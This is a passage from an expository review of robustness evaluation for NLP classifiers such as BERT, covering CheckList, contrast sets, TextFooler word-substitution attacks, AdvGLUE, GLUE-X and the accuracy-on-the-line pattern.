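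BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 development items that contain a negation, but failed 74% of a set of template sentences testing negation, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The film reviews in SST-2 offer other clues to the reviewer's opinion, while the template leaves only the negation. Some of BERT's other failures on CheckList are less informative about the model. It failed 98% of tests in which a sentence like "This aircraft is not private" should count as neutral, but SST-2 has no neutral label, so BERT had never seen one in training.

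As with HANS, a failure rate on template sentences can't be converted into an error rate on real text. CheckList is better suited to finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test BERT on QQP. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 faults they rated as worth investigating. Those given the list of skills found 5.5, and those also given the templates found 6.2. A Microsoft team found many new faults in its commercial sentiment model in a session of about five hours with CheckList, although it already tested the model extensively.

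### Contrast sets

Directional tests need a rule that reliably produces a new correct answer, and such rules are hard to write. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that software able to change an item's correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. They therefore had experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, edit test items by hand. The experts made small edits that usually changed the correct answer, and they worked without seeing a model's answers so that the items would not target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes.

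A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited versions. The main measure, contrast consistency, extends pair accuracy to sets of any size. It is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. For $S$ sets $C_1,\dots,C_S$, that is

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\prod_{(x',y')\in C_s}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y'].$$

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them from GLUE. The table shows five of them, with scores as percentages on each dataset's own metric. For four datasets, Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and the same number of edited items that someone else had written.

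| Dataset and model | Original | Edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim), RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions), RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| Quoref (who a passage refers to), XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
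| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case), RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did almost as well on most of the edited items as on the originals, so harder questions alone don't explain the falls in the models' scores. Quoref is a partial exception, where people lost nearly seven points and the model lost 15. Consistency isn't comparable between datasets, because an IMDb set contains one edited review and a BoolQ set contains nearly five edited questions on average.

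The IMDb figures also show that in more than a fifth of the pairs, BERT gave both reviews the same label even though the edit had reversed the sentiment. It was wrong on 6.2% of original reviews and 15.8% of edited ones, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, so there can have been almost no pairs in which it got both reviews wrong. In nearly all the failed pairs, it got exactly one right. Because there are only two labels and the reviews in a pair have opposite sentiments, it must have given both the same label.

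One of the other five models was a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. It had to decide whether "with" belongs to the verb or the noun in sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". Its consistency was 17.3%, although it scores 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues infer that it had a fixed preference for each combination of verb, noun and preposition and hardly used the words that followed.

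Experts can't write every possible edit, so a high consistency score is weak evidence of skill, although a low one is still evidence of a fault. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power" for this reason.

### Passing one kind of test by ignoring the input

A model that gives the same answer to everything never changes its answer when a test item is reworded, but it fails every contrast set in which the correct answer changes. On WNLI, for example, the fine-tuned BERT in Neerudu and colleagues' study scored 65.1%, the same score a model gets by always choosing the more common answer. Its robustness score was 1.00 whether the edit dropped nouns, dropped verbs or swapped words. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests, a classifier that uses only words and short phrases was perfectly consistent across rewordings of one dataset, but its accuracy was 52.4%, where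 guessing gives 50%.

Ignoring part of the input has a similar effect. Besides shuffling whole sentences, Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns in items that BERT and two related models had classified correctly, producing questions like "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept the same answer for 96.5% of these items on MRPC and 86.9% on Quora question pairs. Swapping two nouns often changes what a sentence means, so many of the answers should probably have changed too. But nobody relabelled the swapped items, so the number of errors is unknown.

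*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) offers a more charitable explanation. It describes a program that uses GPT-2 to arrange the unordered words of a GLUE sentence into a plausible order. BERT scored nearly as well on these reconstructions as on the originals, except on CoLA. This suggests that the words of a GLUE sentence are usually enough to infer their order, so a model that does this with scrambled sentences will lose little accuracy. It would lose much more accuracy on a contrast set, where the correct order may be the less expected one.

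A model can also make the opposite error and change its answer after almost any edit. Such a model would do well on label-changing edits and badly on paraphrases. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats the two faults as separate failure modes in image recognition. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test of large language models, measures both, but it takes its label-changing items from existing contrast sets, so it has them for only a few datasets. Meaning-preserving edits are much easier to automate, which may help explain why published robustness figures so often cover only that kind of edit.

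### Who decides that the meaning is the same

All these results depend on someone's judgement of whether two versions deserve the same answer. In the RTE study, Verma and colleagues removed 52 items, 4.4% of the total, that had already passed the crowdworkers' check of meaning. If these had stayed in, a perfect model would have changed its answer on all of them and shown a flip rate of 4.4%, more than half of RoBERTa's 8.0%.

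Some doubtful cases probably remain. "Will top $150 million" is close in meaning to the original "is expected to top $150 million", but it is a firmer prediction. The difference doesn't matter here because the hypothesis is qualified with "probably", but it might if the hypothesis presented the cost as certain.

Srikanth and colleagues deliberately used a looser standard. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount", because it has the same bearing on whether the man is smiling. One of them judged every rewording, and three other people judged a sample of 100. Agreement among the four was 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That means two judges disagreed on between 3% and 10% of rewordings, depending on what share of the sample was valid. The flip rates being studied are about as large. A disputed rewording doesn't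 necessarily change the correct answer, but a difference of one or two points between models is too small to trust.

Stricter checking may also have removed harder but legitimate rewordings along with the bad ones. Fewer than one in ten of the 14,400 machine-written RTE sentences passed, and these were the ones crowdworkers found closest to the original. Srikanth and colleagues tried using inference models as judges and found them too strict. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) searches for edits that make a model fail, and accepts a rewording only if the model under test classifies the two versions as equivalent. A changed answer is then inconsistent with the model's own classification, whether or not a person would agree that the versions are equivalent.

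Wrong labels in the original dataset matter much more for contrast sets than for a count of changed answers, because a contrast set counts only if the model matches every label, while a count of changed answers requires only that both versions deserve the same answer. People matched the IMDb labels on 94.3% of original reviews and 93.9% of edited ones. If their mismatches on the two versions were unrelated, they would match both labels in about 89% of pairs. BERT matched both in 77.8%, about 11 points below that estimate and 22 below a perfect score.

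## Adversarial word substitution and whether it preserves meaning

An adversarial search uses a model's answers to choose its edits, whereas the people who reworded RTE items and wrote contrast sets worked without seeing any. A program edits a sentence, checks how the model's answer shifts, and keeps the most damaging edits, repeating this until the answer changes or no options remain. Researchers call the program an attack and an edited sentence that changes the answer an adversarial example.

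Searches for adversarial word substitutions estimate a model's worst-case accuracy, and the estimates for BERT are very low. How much of the drop in accuracy reflects errors by BERT depends on whether the original labels are still correct for the edited sentences.

### How TextFooler finds a failure

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack called TextFooler, which doesn't need the model's weights. It sends sentences to the model and reads the probability the model returns for each label.

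TextFooler first ranks the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $F_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ for sentence $x$, and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the sentence without word $j$, the word's importance is

$$I_j = F_y(x)-F_y(x_{\setminus j}).$$

If deleting a word is enough to change the model's answer, the word's score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler does not replace very common words such as "the" and "none".

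TextFooler then takes the most influential word and collects up to 50 replacements whose vectors are close to that word's vector. These vectors come from a collection adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler drops candidates with a different part of speech and puts each of the others into the sentence. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns the original sentence and each new version into vectors, and TextFooler rejects any candidate that produces a sentence vector too far from the original's.

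If one of the surviving candidates changes the model's answer, the search stops. If several do, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, TextFooler keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's probability and goes on to the next word.

One negative film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a recurrent network then classified the review as positive. The table shows how the same procedure affected the smaller BERT on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. One of these, MR, consists of single sentences from film reviews.

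| | MR (sentiment) | MNLI, matched (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Share of words changed | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Average length of text | 20 words | 11 words |
| Average queries to the model per item | 166 | 78 |

TextFooler therefore changed about three words in a typical review and two in a typical inference item.

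### Why this is not an error rate for ordinary text

An accuracy of 11.5% after the attack doesn't mean that BERT would misread most reviews if their writers had chosen other words. It means that for most reviews, a program with many attempts could find some wording that BERT got wrong. Suppose a model fails on a share $q$ of an item's rewordings, and that a tester tries $k$ of them at random. If the failures are independent, the chance that the model survives all the attempts is

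$$(1-q)^k.$$

With $q=2\%$ and $k=100$, that is 13%. A model that handles 98% of rewordings correctly would look almost helpless in such a test.

BERT's answer also stayed the same on about 13% of the MR sentences it had originally classified correctly. But we can't work out its true failure rate from that figure, because TextFooler's attempts are neither random nor independent, since each one builds on the most damaging edit so far.

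In a control that shows how much the guidance matters, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, while still searching for the most damaging replacements. BERT's accuracy on MR was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the guided attack. Even 68.3% is a pessimistic figure for ordinary rewording, because the program still tried many replacements for each word. When Verma and colleagues paraphrased RTE items without consulting a model, BERT's accuracy did not fall.

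Many of the failures are also specific to one model. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT full-length film reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool two older networks, BERT classified 90.2% and 87.9% correctly, close to its usual accuracy on that dataset. Edits to short image-caption pairs from SNLI transferred better, and BERT classified only 67.7% and 59.3% of those pairs correctly, compared with 89.4% normally.

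### What readers made of the edited sentences

TextFooler's developers had two native English speakers judge 100 edited sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI, and the results were reassuring. Their labels for the original and edited versions agreed for 92% of the MR sentences and 85% of the SNLI ones. The edited sentences' average similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), was 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

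Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that asking about similarity was too easy a test, because two sentences that differ by a few words look similar whatever they mean. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Both scores are well below 4, the level at which people on average agree.

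In one successful attack on BERT, TextFooler changed praise for a film whose makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to say that they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, which was arguably not a mistake. A grammar checker found more errors in the new version than in the original for half of TextFooler's edits.

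*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these surveys, had more mixed results. It showed 378 people reviews that nine attacks had edited to fool a compact version of BERT. Participants gave 71.9% of the edited reviews their official label, compared with 88.8% of the originals, so the edits changed the apparent sentiment of perhaps one review in six, beyond the normal level of disagreement. Results varied widely by attack. For two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements, participants matched the label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. For TextFooler, they matched it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly below the rate for the originals.

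These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. Changing "ride" to "motorbike" spoils the meaning of a sentence but needn't affect whether the review is favourable. TextFooler's edits to reviews often damage the meaning but usually leave the label correct. In inference, a small change in meaning can more easily change the label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a running kid in a red hat entails "a kid is running", but if the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral. The Dyrmishi survey covered only sentiment, so its good result for TextFooler doesn't carry over to MNLI.

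### Why near-synonyms go wrong

Few of the words that these programs try are synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, found the 30 nearest words to each in the same kind of vector space, and checked them against WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense that the sentence required, and another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. About 27 were neither synonyms of the original word in any sense nor other forms of it.

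WordNet is a strict test, since a word can fit a particular sentence without appearing in its lists. These candidates also still had to pass an attack's later filters, so the count shows how heavily attacks depend on those filters, not how many final edits are bad.

Taking substitutes from a dictionary of synonyms doesn't ensure that they preserve meaning either. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" means to speak well of something, and "commend" could replace it. WordNet also lists "urge", which fits a different sense of "recommend", to push for something. The PWWS attack takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense applies. Of the 26,600 substitutions it made in news stories, Chiang and Lee classified 75.4% as using the wrong sense and 20.2% as using the right one. They identified the senses with software, which makes errors, but the imbalance is large.

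### Success rates under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues rebuilt TextFooler with stricter limits. They used human ratings of whether the meaning stayed the same to set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.90 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They also added a grammar checker but left the search unchanged. The success rate in the table is the share of BERT's correct answers that the attack changed.

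| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On MR, a success rate of 10.6% would leave BERT with an accuracy of about 77% instead of 11.5%. Most of the original fall in accuracy therefore came from edits that the strict filters reject. The limit on word vectors accounted for most of the reduction in the success rate. Without it, the success rate on MR rose to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

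Strict filters can also make a model look more robust than it is, because they reject valid rewordings along with bad ones. For example, a similarity test might reject "commend" but accept "recommends". One edit that passed the filters changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a negative review, and BERT then called the review positive, which is a real fault. A more exhaustive search within the same limits used about 4,400 queries per item instead of 27 and succeeded only slightly more often (12.0%), so the low success rate on MR isn't caused by stopping the search too early. But that rate covers only very similar sentences, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle freer paraphrases that keep the meaning.

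Their comparison also reversed Jin and colleagues' finding that TextFooler beat the genetic algorithm. With the same filters for both, the genetic algorithm's search succeeded more often, so TextFooler's advantage had come from looser limits on what counted as a valid edit. Success rates from different papers can't be compared unless the filters match.

### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, turned these methods into a fixed benchmark, AdvGLUE. They applied 14 methods to five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. The methods include TextFooler and four other word-level attacks, one of which inserts typos. Others rearrange a sentence's grammar or add distractions, such as a random web address or "and true is true". The benchmark also includes items that people wrote or built from templates, some of them from CheckList and ANLI. The test set has 4,978 items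 with hidden labels.

The word-level attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. An edited item had to make all three answer wrongly, with no more than 15% of its words changed. Five crowdworkers then labelled each item that passed, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report that around 90% of generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their breakdown doesn't support that wording. The table gives the average for the five word-level attacks on two of the tasks.

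| What happened to the edited items | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool all three models | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| People agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 5.6% |

Software removed most of the edited items before anyone read them, including edits that failed to fool RoBERTa but may have preserved the meaning perfectly. People rejected 12% to 14% of all the edited items for SST-2 and MNLI, but of the items they read, they rejected 53% for SST-2 and 71% for MNLI. Some of these rejections must come from labels that were already uncertain, since annotators often disagree even on unedited MNLI items.

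The order of the filters probably raised the human rejection rate. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, all three models should change their answers, so the item passes the first filter. A search for shared failures therefore collects invalid edits as well as real weaknesses. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found a similar pattern in a different test. People judged that a synonym swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of original sentences, but in only 71% of the altered sentences that a search had constructed to expose a failure.

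Human checkers rejected typos much less often than near-synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the typo items that reached them and 63% of TextFooler's. When an attack replaces a word with a different one, readers can't recover the original the way they can recover "bubble" from "bybble".

### Scores on items chosen because BERT and RoBERTa failed

The next table compares the large versions of six models on AdvGLUE and on ordinary items from the same five GLUE tasks. ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa are later encoders that build on BERT. The copies of BERT and RoBERTa tested here are not the ones the attacks targeted.

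| Model | Ordinary GLUE items | AdvGLUE | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, which is expected given how the test items were selected. At least 65% of the items passed a filter that kept only examples both BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, so the copies targeted by the attacks would score zero on them. A fresh copy of BERT shares many of the same errors. AdvGLUE is therefore biased against BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, and the differences in the table can't be attributed to robustness alone.

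Wang, Xu and colleagues reply that their items expose weaknesses common to many models. ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa was a target and ELECTRA was not, so the bias isn't the whole explanation. But one model isn't enough to determine how large the bias is, and ELECTRA is closely related to the targets.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of selection more directly, without editing any text. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four existing datasets, including MNLI, by removing the items that were easy for that model. Filtering with a strong model made the remaining items harder for nearly every model. When one version of DeBERTa was the filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI items. Scores fell far more for models built on the same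 pretrained network as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter.

Part of that instability may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because models' rankings can change easily when their scores are all close to chance. The filters also kept a disproportionate share of items on which annotators disagreed. AdvGLUE's human check guards against that problem, but it does not prevent models from scoring lower because they resemble the model used as the filter.

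AdvGLUE is least reliable for comparing BERT with later systems. The scores above date from 2021 and don't cover current models. A newer model with a different design could score well on AdvGLUE because it makes different mistakes from BERT's, even if a new search would find just as many. The benchmark is close to a worst-case test for BERT, but a model that the attacks never targeted is only being tested on a fixed list of awkward sentences that other models got wrong. Comparing worst cases fairly requires running the search again on each model, with the same filters and the same number of attempts.

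### The dispute over small substitutions

Better filters would not satisfy everyone. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, who wrote *The King is Naked*, argue that the field took its idea of robustness from image research without asking whether it suits language. An image classifier $f$ is robust at an image $x$ if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ is the distance between the two images and $\varepsilon$ is small. This works for pictures because nobody can see a tiny change in every pixel, so the correct label must stay the same. The usual version for text replaces pixels with word vectors and allows each word to move a short distance.

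Such a neighbourhood contains some sentences it should exclude, as the "motorbike" review shows. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also object that it leaves out most of language. "The film is good" and "Nobody could call this film bad" express much the same opinion, but word-for-word swaps cannot turn one into the other. A model could be perfectly stable under small substitutions and still mishandle negation, mixed opinions or sarcasm.

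They propose testing for what they call semantic robustness. The tester picks a linguistic phenomenon that people handle reliably, generates many sentences containing it, and checks whether the model handles them as people do. They report that semantic robustness can improve performance on complex linguistic phenomena.

One advantage of the older definition is that a small, precisely defined set of substitutions sometimes allows a proof that none of them changes the model's answer, which no search can provide. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, one method of proof is hard to adapt to Transformers such as BERT, and another covers only words in a list of synonyms that is hard to make complete. Semantic robustness covers a much wider set of edits but offers no such guarantee. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concede that it is harder to implement, and, as with CheckList, it reveals only the faults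 that someone thought to test for.

### When someone profits from the error

Worst-case tests are still useful for something like a spam filter, where the sender needs only one wording that gets through. But Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news, phishing and hate speech also have to work on human readers after they pass the machine. A false story about "Donald Hobo" may escape a detector, but it won't convince readers. Participants in their survey identified 60.3% of the edited reviews as computer-altered. They had been told to expect such text, so someone scrolling through a news feed would probably notice less.

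How realistic a filter is depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues contrast a student who needs correct grammar to get a plagiarised essay past a checker with someone distributing illegal copies of a document, whose readers know the text has been altered and don't mind. Strict filters suit the first case, but using them in the second would understate the danger.

The direction of the error also matters. On a fake news dataset, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%, using about 4,400 queries per article. Jin and colleagues noticed that it was much easier to make BERT call a real article fake than to make it call a fake one real. Someone spreading false stories needs the second kind of error, so the overall drop in accuracy exaggerates the threat from such an attacker. A realistic test would count only the errors that help the attacker, and would limit the search to the number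 of queries and the information that the attacker could get.

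## Whether more accurate models are more robust: comparisons across many models

A researcher can also train many models on the same data, test them on datasets from elsewhere, and check whether the models with higher benchmark scores do better there too. They usually do when the scores are far apart. When two models score within about a point of each other, the benchmark is a much poorer guide to which will do better on new data.

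### GLUE-X

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept GLUE's training data and replaced its test data. They fine-tuned 19 models on every GLUE task except WNLI, which has too little data, and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For example, a sentiment model trained on phrases and sentences from film reviews had to classify product reviews from Amazon. They also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, for a total of 21 models.

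The table shows the results for ELECTRA-large, which had the highest average on both GLUE and GLUE-X. The last column gives the correlation, calculated from the published scores, between the 19 fine-tuned models' scores on the original task and their scores on the new data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lay exactly on a rising straight line.

| Task | New test data | ELECTRA-large, GLUE | ELECTRA-large, new data | People, new data | Correlation, 19 models |
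|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 0.85 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 0.98 |
| QNLI | Questions about news stories | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 0.92 |
| RTE | Science sentences, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 0.95 |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 0.60 |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 0.71 |
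| STS-B | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 0.95 |
| CoLA | School English exams | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 89.18 | 74.62 | 80.14 | 0.96 |

Every fine-tuned model lost part of its GLUE score, about 20% on average. ELECTRA-large lost the least (16.3%) and the smallest GPT-2 the most (22.9%). The smaller BERT's score fell from 82.1 to 64.1.

Part of this fall may not reflect poor generalisation, because the new items could be harder or follow different labelling conventions. GPT-3.5 provides a rough check because it was given only one GLUE example per label, so it had little opportunity to learn GLUE's quirks. Its average still fell by 11.5 points, from 78.4 to 66.9, compared with a fall of 14.6 points for ELECTRA-large. This suggests that much of the fall comes from the new test sets themselves. But Yang and colleagues caution that some of these datasets may have been in GPT-3.5's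 pretraining data, and they tested it on only 1,000 items per task.

The labelling problem is clearest in CoLA, where scores fell the most. The new items come from high-school English exams. One is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." It counts as unacceptable because the reply doesn't fit the question. A model trained to judge single sentences has had little training in judging whether a reply fits a question.

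### What the human score depends on

Yang and colleagues emphasise that no model matched people, who averaged 81.3 or 80.1 depending on which of the paper's two sets of human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP is used. They were still adjusting those scores.

The annotators had a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. They read basic instructions and a few examples from the original GLUE task, then labelled 1,000 items from each new dataset. This resembles the models' situation, since the models were also trained on data from one source and tested on data from another. But the annotators would probably have matched each new dataset's labels more often if they had read its own guidelines. They also saw only a handful of examples, whereas fine-tuning on MNLI gives a model 393,000.

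People beat the best model on five of the eight tasks. Their 21-point lead on the exam questions accounts for nearly half of their average lead over ELECTRA-large.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that people's scores fall less than models' when the data changes, since the human score fell by only about 8%, from 87.1 to 80.1. However, the 87.1 comes from Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers on GLUE, who were different people with different instructions. Without WNLI, which GLUE-X omits, those crowdworkers averaged 86.0, so the human fall is probably smaller than 8%.

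### How closely GLUE-X follows GLUE

Across the 19 fine-tuned models, each extra point on GLUE came with about 1.2 extra points on GLUE-X. Most models lay within about a point of a straight line fitted to the scores.

Yang and colleagues find a linear relationship for most tasks, with the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, as exceptions. They call the relationship for MRPC inverse in one place and extremely weak in another. But the correlations in their own scores are positive, at 0.60 for MRPC and 0.71 for QQP, so better models still tended to do better on the new data, though less reliably than on the other tasks.

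The correlation is probably weaker on QQP because the models' original scores hardly differed. All 19 models scored between 88.6 and 90.6 on the original task, while their scores on the new data ranged from 64.8 to 77.2.

On MRPC, the three T5 models ranked highest on the new data, with T5-small rising from 15th on the original task to second. T5's developers mixed labelled tasks into its pretraining, and if these included Quora pairs, part of the "new" test data for MRPC was not new to T5.

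Yang and colleagues also argue that the type of model matters more than its size. T5's three sizes lost similar shares of their GLUE scores (17.0%, 18.5% and 18.6%). But size clearly made a difference for ELECTRA, although not a steady one. Its large, base and small versions lost 16.3%, 21.1% and 20.2%, a spread of 4.8 points, compared with 6.6 points across all 19 models.

### The linear pattern in image recognition

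In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found an even closer relationship for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on two sets of test images, one similar to its training images and one from another source. When the two sets were CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a newer set collected in much the same way, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models. For satellite images taken in later years, the figure was 98.4%.

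The line becomes straighter after a change of scale, because accuracy can't go above 100% and a straight line eventually would. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. With accuracy $a$ on the original data and $b$ on the new data, the pattern is

$$\Phi^{-1}(b)\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+c,$$

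where $m$ and $c$ are the slope and offset for that pair of datasets. Training a model for longer, enlarging it or giving it more examples of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

A model can therefore improve on new data just by becoming more accurate in general. To separate this from a gain in robustness, Taori and colleagues had proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is the distance between a model's accuracy on the new data and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

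$$\text{effective robustness}=b-\Phi\big(m\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+c\big).$$

Suppose that models with 90% accuracy on the original data usually score 75% on the new data. A model that scores 90% and 79% has an effective robustness of four points. If another model scores 94% and 81%, and 81% is the usual score for models with 94% accuracy on the original data, its effective robustness is zero, even though it's more accurate on both datasets.

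Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why such lines occur. They model each class as a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The change of data moves the clouds in a random direction and changes how far apart and how spread out they are. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a given classifier relies on, so the move does little to favour one classifier over another. The change in distance and spread affects all the classifiers by the same rule, which produces a line.

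The argument fails if someone chooses the direction after looking at the classifiers, as TextFooler does when it searches for damaging words. Miller and colleagues note that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack.

The line also fit poorly in some cases without an adversary. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. When random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation.

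### Whether the line holds for language

Some language data follow the pattern. Miller and colleagues report that earlier researchers found it when they rebuilt the SQuAD reading test. Another benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) says each task has one in-distribution dataset and three from elsewhere. A survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that scores on the two kinds of dataset were positively correlated.

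In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) assumed that better in-distribution accuracy usually improves accuracy on data from other distributions, and asked what lifts a model above that trend. One idea was that a model that needs fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy has less chance to learn the dataset's quirks. They used 14 datasets covering inference, sentiment and reading comprehension. They trained copies of each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy.

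Three changes reduced the number of examples a model needed, but none improved effective robustness on every task:

| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT models | Little effect | Improved | Little effect |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | Improved | Improved | Little effect |
| Wording the task as a prompt during fine-tuning | Improved with little training data | Improved with little training data | Not tested |

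These are averages, and some pairs of datasets showed the opposite pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, the larger models had lower effective robustness. They scored higher on SST-2's single sentences but no higher on IMDb's full-length reviews, so they fell below the line.

Models that had seen no labelled examples did no better than the line either, but in Miller and colleagues' image experiments, classifiers that were not trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the new images. Avoiding a dataset's quirks therefore seems to help less reliably in language than in images, at least for the models Liu and colleagues tested.

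In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that beats the trend on one new dataset also beats it on others. They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested each model repeatedly during training on seven other inference datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the model's accuracy from its in-domain accuracy at the same point in training, and recorded how far the actual accuracy was above or below the prediction. This difference is close to effective robustness, except that the curve is fitted to one model throughout its training instead of to many finished models.

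If $e^{1}$ and $e^{2}$ are the lists of differences for two datasets, the partial correlation is

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}(e^{1},e^{2}).$$

A positive partial correlation means the model tended to beat its expected score on both datasets at the same points in training. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive value for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent.

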